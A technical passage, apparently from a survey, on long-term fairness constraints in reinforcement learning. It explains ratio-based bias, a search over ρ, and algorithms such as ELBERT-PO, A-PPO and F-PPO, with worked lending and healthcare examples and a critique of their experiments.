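The bank can try a grid of values for ρ instead of every value. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach for classifiers that make a single round of decisions. If the bank allows an extra gap of ε, it can solve one problem for each window from iε to (i + 1)ε + δ, with i = 0, 1, 2, .... With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, 95 windows cover all rates from 0 to 1. The rates of any policy with a bias of at most 0.05 fit inside one of these windows, so the best solution earns at least as much as the best fair policy and has a bias of at most 0.06. If supply can exceed demand,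 the bank needs more windows.

Celis and colleagues wanted to handle predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. The denominator of that share is the number of people approved, which depends on the classifier. They observe that the original constraint may therefore be non-convex, but that fixed lower and upper limits on each group's share can be rearranged into linear constraints.

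The two towns show why a single constrained problem can't replace the whole family. Opening a branch in either town is perfectly fair, but choosing between them by coin toss has a bias of 0.98. In an ordinary constrained problem, any random mixture of two acceptable policies is also acceptable. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls the convexity of the set of visit frequencies essential to analyzing such problems, but a limit on the bias can split this set into separate pieces.

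Reinforcement learning already has a similar method for maximising a ratio. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) shows that the policy with the highest ratio of expected reward to expected cost also maximises the expected total of r − ρk, where r is the reward for a step, k is its cost and ρ is the best achievable ratio. That ratio is unknown at first, but the agent can find it by repeated guessing. Suppose a rover can earn 10 in 4 hours or 6 in 2 hours. With ρ = 0, it chooses the first option, which earns 2.5 per hour. With ρ = 2.5, the options are worth 0 and 1, so it switches to the second, which earns 3 per hour. With ρ = 3, they are worth −2 and 0, so it stays with the second. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this scheme, which Dinkelbach published in 1967. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011) similarly solves a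 sequence of linear programs.

In these papers the ratio is the objective, so each guess improves on the last. When the ratio is in a constraint instead, the reward can have several peaks as ρ changes. If the bank's only choice is between the two towns and δ is 0.1, it can meet the limits when ρ is 0 or when ρ is at least 0.9, but at almost no value in between. A search that moved ρ in small steps could get stuck at the less profitable town. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem, where the limit is on the gap between groups' returns. It updates one group's policy at a time and treats the other group's return as fixed, which turns the limit into ordinary budgets, but it acknowledges that this may miss the best solution.

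The number of groups is less of an obstacle. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) develops methods for handling many groups at once when the constraints are linear, or in some cases convex, in the mixture of policies. The limits for a fixed ρ are linear, so they meet this condition.

The assumption of positive demand matters because the bank could otherwise meet the red group's two conditions by discouraging every red person from applying. Red supply and red demand would both be zero, so the conditions would hold for any ρ because 0 ≤ 0. The search would then accept this policy for any ρ that suits the blue group's rate. The bank can prevent this by requiring each group's expected demand to stay above some minimum, which is another ordinary limit on a total.

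#### If the policy doesn't affect demand

The search is unnecessary if each group's expected demand is the same under every policy. D_blue and D_red are then constants, and the limit on the bias for two groups becomes

−δ ≤ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( S_blue(sₜ, aₜ) / D_blue − S_red(sₜ, aₜ) / D_red ) ] ≤ δ

This is a pair of limits on one expected total, so a single constrained Markov decision process is enough.

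Whether this case applies depends on both the market and the definition of fairness. In Xu and colleagues' lending simulation, each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the bank has done before, so demand under demographic parity would be fixed. But the simulation uses equal opportunity, where demand counts only applicants who would repay, and the bank's earlier loans change the number of such applicants.

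### What "directly" rules out

The claim of Xu and colleagues holds in a strong sense for step-wise methods, because no rule based only on each step's original state and action can allow exactly the policies with a small long-term bias. A designer has to change the state, for example by adding running totals to it, or accept a stricter constraint, such as the fixed band.

The claim that safety methods do not carry over directly is weaker for cumulative methods. It is false when the policy doesn't affect demand, because one ordinary problem then expresses the constraint exactly. When the policy does affect demand, a family of such problems can replace the constraint. The lack of a Bellman equation is therefore more an inconvenience than a barrier, though searching that family with 95 training runs of a large neural network could be a considerable inconvenience. Xu and colleagues avoid the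 search by deriving a gradient for the bias itself.

The two routes also protect people at different times. The search over ρ makes the finished policy fair on average but doesn't limit what the bank does while learning. A bank that keeps to a fixed band from its first day is fair during learning as well. Under demographic parity, the bank can stay within the band without exploration because it can count its applicants and approvals. Under equal opportunity, it doesn't know who would repay, so it has to learn whether a decision is inside the band, just as a rover has to learn whether a slope is safe.

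## Methods that reduce long-term unfairness

A search over ρ can take dozens of training runs. Xu and colleagues instead train a policy with a penalty on the long-term bias, the gap between the groups' ratios of total supply to total demand. Their algorithm, ELBERT-PO (Equal Long-term Benefit Rate policy optimisation), builds on the policy gradient, a standard method for training neural-network policies.

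### Policy gradients and advantages

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to raise the expected total reward J fastest. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

∇J(π) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) A(s, a) ]

The advantage A(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, minus the average total it can expect from that state. Suppose a bank approves and rejects a certain type of applicant equally often. If approval leads to an expected total of 5 and rejection to 3, the average is 4, so the advantage is +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and the update makes approval more likely.

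Adding the same number to the advantage of every action in a state has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the policy can't make all its actions more likely at once.

The algorithm estimates advantages using sampled runs and a second network that predicts the value of each state. ELBERT-PO and competing methods all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one round of updates.

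### The slope of a ratio

ELBERT-PO maximises

J(π) − α b(π)²

where b(π) is the long-term bias and the designer chooses the weight α. The difficulty is the gradient of b(π), which is not an expected total. But each group's rate is a ratio of two expected totals, S and D, and the quotient rule from calculus gives

∇( S / D ) = ∇S / D − S ∇D / D²

Both ∇S and ∇D are ordinary policy gradients, with supply or demand in place of reward. Suppose the red group has an expected supply of 30 and an expected demand of 100. One more unit of supply raises its rate by 1/100 = 0.01, and one more unit of demand lowers it by 30/10,000 = 0.003. Adding one unit of each therefore raises the rate by about 0.007, from 30% to 30.7%.

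Supply and demand have their own advantages, which combine with the ordinary one:

A_fair = A − α Σ_g w_g ( A_g^S / D_g − S_g A_g^D / D_g² )

w_g measures how fast the squared bias grows when group g's rate rises. With two groups, it is twice the difference between that group's rate and the other's. If the blue rate is 50%, w is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4 for the red group. An action that adds one to both red supply and red demand then gains 0.4 × 0.007 × α, which is 2.8 if α = 1,000. The bank will favour this action if it reduces expected profit by less than 2.8.

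The advantage estimates include later effects, so if a loan improves a red borrower's credit score, the supply and demand from future applications count too. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO, except that it needs one value network for reward and two for each group, or 11 for five groups.

Squaring the bias makes the penalty weak when the bias is small. At a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 20, the same action would gain only about 0.28. Suppose the bank's profit rises by 10 for each percentage point of bias. The bank then maximises 1,000b − αb², which gives a bias of 500/α. This is 0.05 when α = 10,000, and it never reaches zero, however large α is. The tolerance δ doesn't appear in the training objective, so a designer who needs b(π) ≤ δ has to try several values of α and measure the resulting bias.

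Following a gradient can also lead to the wrong solution. In the earlier two-town example, choosing either town every time is fair, but choosing by coin toss is not. A large penalty therefore pushes the policy towards whichever town it already chooses more often, even if the other is more profitable. The search over ρ would compare both towns.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the bias depends only on the highest and lowest rates. If three groups have rates of 80%, 78% and 50%, the exact gradient lowers only the 80% rate until it drops below 78%, then switches to the other group. ELBERT-PO smooths this out with

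b_soft = (1/β) log Σ_g exp(β z_g) + (1/β) log Σ_g exp(−β z_g)

where z_g is the rate of group g. With β = 20, about 60% of the downward pressure falls on the group at 80% and 40% on the group at 78%.

The smoothed bias is never below the true bias and exceeds it by at most 2 log(M)/β for M groups. With five groups and β = 20, the excess can be up to 0.16, which is large if the target bias is a few hundredths. However, the smoothed bias is lowest when all the rates are equal, so minimising it still pushes them towards equality. In tests, β = 1 left a relatively large bias, while β = 20 and β = 100 ended at the same level of bias.

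### Tests in three simulated environments

| Environment | Decision at each step | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve or reject one applicant | Approved applicants who would repay | All applicants who would repay |
| Vaccination | Vaccinate one person in a social network, or nobody | Vaccinations in a community | New infections in it |
| Attention allocation | Divide 30 units among 5 sites | Incidents discovered at a site | Incidents that occur there |

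In the lending environment, one group starts with lower credit scores, and repaid loans raise a group's scores. In the vaccination environment, infection spreads between neighbours in the network, and recovered people can become susceptible again. In the third environment, each unit of attention can discover one incident. Incidents become rarer at sites that receive attention and more common at sites that receive none.

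Xu and colleagues compared ELBERT-PO with three other versions of PPO. G-PPO maximises reward and ignores fairness. R-PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, based on the bias so far. A-PPO changes the advantage instead.

In lending, ELBERT-PO reached a bias of 0.02, which was 87.5% below G-PPO (implying a bias of 0.16 for G-PPO) and over 75% below R-PPO and A-PPO. In vaccination, ELBERT-PO and R-PPO both reached a bias of 0.01, but R-PPO earned much less reward. In attention allocation, ELBERT-PO had the lowest bias and the highest reward.

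The vaccination and attention allocation results above come from harder versions of those tasks. Xu and colleagues made them harder because the methods had nearly tied on bias in the original versions, apart from G-PPO in vaccination. Even G-PPO had a bias of only about 0.05 in the original attention task. Making the tasks harder is a reasonable way to find out where methods differ, but it means that ELBERT-PO's advantage depends on the task. The lending results are stronger evidence because they didn't make that environment harder.

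The reward comparisons are less convincing. In lending, a larger α led to higher reward, although a penalty can't raise the best possible reward. Training for reward alone must have failed to find the best policy, so these tests can't show how much fairness lowers the achievable reward.

### A-PPO and correction one step at a time

A-PPO comes from Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. Let Δₜ be the gap in the groups' running rates at step t, and ω the gap that the designer will tolerate. A-PPO replaces the advantage with

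β₀ A(sₜ, aₜ) − β₁ (Δₜ − ω)₊ − β₂ (Δₜ₊₁ − Δₜ)₊

and applies the β₂ term only if Δₜ is above ω. The β₁ term penalises a gap that is already too large, and the β₂ term penalises an action after which the gap widens.

The β₁ term depends on the current state but not on the action, so it cancels out of the policy gradient on average, apart from side effects of PPO's clipping. Only the β₂ term distinguishes fairer actions from less fair ones, and it covers only the next step.

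A-PPO's step-wise penalty can discourage actions that reduce unfairness only later. Suppose a bank approves 50% of blue applicants and has approved 30 of 100 red applicants. Advertising in red neighbourhoods would bring in 50 more red applicants before the bank has money to lend them. The red approval rate would fall to 30/150, or 20%, and the gap would widen from 20 to 30 points. If the bank then approved the next 100 red applicants, the rate would rise to 130/250, or 52%. A-PPO penalises the first step and gives no credit for the later improvement, whereas ELBERT-PO's advantages would count both.

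Xu and colleagues suggest that A-PPO's larger bias in the vaccination task shows that looking one step ahead can be insufficient. This is plausible, but their settings may also have contributed. In attention allocation, Yu and colleagues gave the β₂ term 12.6 times the weight of the ordinary advantage, whereas Xu and colleagues gave it 0.15 times. Xu and colleagues also used lower relative weights than Yu and colleagues in the other two environments. The two implementations may scale the terms differently, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but a higher β₂ weight might have reduced A-PPO's bias.

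The result also says little about step-wise constraints. A-PPO discourages some actions but never forbids any, unlike the fairness shields described earlier.

Yu and colleagues tested CPO, a safe reinforcement learning method, with fairness as its constraint. It was among the fairest methods in lending and vaccination, but it made no profit in lending and earned the least reward in vaccination. In a harder attention task with 6 units for 10 sites, it matched A-PPO on fairness, though PPO trained two to three times faster. Xu and colleagues did not include CPO in their comparison, so their experiments don't test whether ELBERT-PO does better than an adapted safety method.

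### Lowering demand to improve the ratio

A group's rate rises when its demand falls, as in the earlier case of discouraged applicants. If the red group has a supply of 30 and a demand of 100, losing ten qualified applicants raises its rate about as much as three extra approvals would.

In Xu and colleagues' lending test, ELBERT-PO reduced the bias partly by lowering the disadvantaged group's demand, though they describe this fall as mild and report a large rise in supply. In attention allocation, the bias fell largely because incidents became rarer at the worst-served site and more common at the best-served one. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the bias fell because one site improved or because another got worse.

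Another weakness of the vaccination measure is that it counts doses given to people who have already recovered. These doses have no effect, yet a policy could use them to narrow the gap.

To keep demand from falling too far, Xu and colleagues propose adding ζD_red(π) to the objective, where ζ is a weight. Because demand is an ordinary total, this only adds ζ times the demand advantage to A_fair. In the example with a gap of 20 points and α = 1,000, losing one qualified red applicant reduces the penalty by about 0.4 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 1.2, so a ζ above about 1.2 would remove the incentive to lose such applicants at that gap. The term rewards higher demand but doesn't guarantee a minimum. Xu and colleagues did not consider it necessary in their three environments.

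More generally, Yu and colleagues warn that the best way to satisfy a fairness formula may not be the most socially acceptable one.

### Missing information and unfairness during training

Neither ELBERT-PO nor A-PPO guarantees fairness while the policy is learning. A bank that trained a policy with ELBERT-PO on real applicants could treat thousands of them unfairly before the bias fell. Training in a simulator avoids this, but the policy's quality then depends on how accurately the simulator models people's responses to decisions.

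The lending simulator also shows which rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues train a second model to predict these missing outcomes, but its errors can hide unfairness. Suppose the bank wants equal shares of each group to be able to repay. If it rejects 80% of red applicants and the model overestimates the rejected applicants' chance of repayment by 10 points, the measured red share is 8 points too high. If the model makes no error for blue applicants, the two shares will look equal when the red share is actually 8 points lower.

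For this measure, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a tolerance if the measured gap and the distortion from prediction errors are each at most half that tolerance. The condition for equal opportunity is stricter. Their algorithm estimates the errors from past approvals and encourages the bank to explore. In partly synthetic environments, it was about as fair as an agent that knew the true outcomes and performed similarly.

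### Closing the gap in qualifications

Equal approval rates can leave one group with much lower credit scores. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) therefore treats fair decisions and equal qualifications as separate goals. It measures the gap in qualifications by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. If one group's scores have the same distribution as the other's but are one level lower, the distance is 1.

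A small distance also limits unfairness in individual decisions. If a rule ignores group membership and its approval probability changes by at most 10 points per score level, a distance of 0.5 limits the gap in approval rates to 5 points.

The F-PPO algorithm adjusts the advantage according to whether the distance grows or shrinks at the next step. It also reverses some lending decisions to keep recent approvals fair. At first it makes no reversals, but the rule loosens during training until the algorithm can reverse almost any decision that the policy isn't nearly certain about.

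In the lending test, both F-PPO and A-PPO kept the short-term bias below 0.1. The distance between the groups' credit scores shrank under F-PPO and grew under A-PPO. A-PPO doesn't try to equalise scores, so this doesn't mean it failed at its own task, but it shows that a policy can look fair by one long-term measure while getting worse by another.

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) require both groups to gain equally in qualifications. A borrower's total gain is the sum of the gains at each step, so it has a Bellman equation and needs no quotient rule. They add the squared difference between the groups' expected gains to PPO as a penalty. But equal gains preserve an existing gap. If blue borrowers start with an average score of 700 and red borrowers with 600, and both groups gain 50 points, their averages are still 100 points apart.

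### Fairness across several tasks

An algorithm can be fair at one task and unfair at another, so *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* limits the gap between two groups' expected returns in every task. For problems with few states, its method uses the same approach as safe exploration. It accepts a policy only if the highest plausible return for one group exceeds the lowest plausible return for the other by no more than the limit. Until it has enough data, it follows a policy already known to be fair. With high probability, every policy it uses during learning stays within the limit.

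This guarantee is much stronger than ELBERT-PO's, but it requires a fair starting policy and applies to differences between totals, not to ratios.

The neural-network version, which updates one group's policy at a time, has no such guarantee. In tests with six pairs of simulated robots, each robot representing a social group, the largest gap across two running tasks was smaller than with a single-task method that alternated between the tasks. The reduction ranged from 17% (406 to 336) to 58% (392 to 166). Robots with different bodies are convenient for testing the algorithm, but the results provide little evidence of how it would treat people.

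### Similar outcomes for similar patients

Averages can hide large differences within a group. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, plan blood-pressure treatment for simulated patients based on US health data. They group patients by risk of heart disease and stroke, then penalise differences between the predicted outcomes of the two most dissimilar patients in each group. In a further step, they move predictions towards those of the patient with the best expected outcome.

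The table shows discounted quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. In each pair, the first number is for training without these additions and the second is for training with them.

| Risk group | Best-off patient | Median patient | Worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 → 32.35 | 31.62 → 32.19 | 29.75 → 31.82 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 → 26.63 | 26.08 → 26.35 | 24.46 → 26.26 |
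| High | 19.78 → 19.78 | 18.64 → 19.63 | 17.06 → 19.37 |

The worst-off patients gain about two years each, and the best-off lose nothing. But a constraint can't raise the best outcome treatment can achieve for a patient, so either the original training had found poor treatment plans, or the higher figures partly reflect the step that pulls predictions towards the best-off patient. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that their constraints act on learned predictions and that approximation errors remain a problem. Running new simulations of the final treatment plans would show how much of the gain is real.
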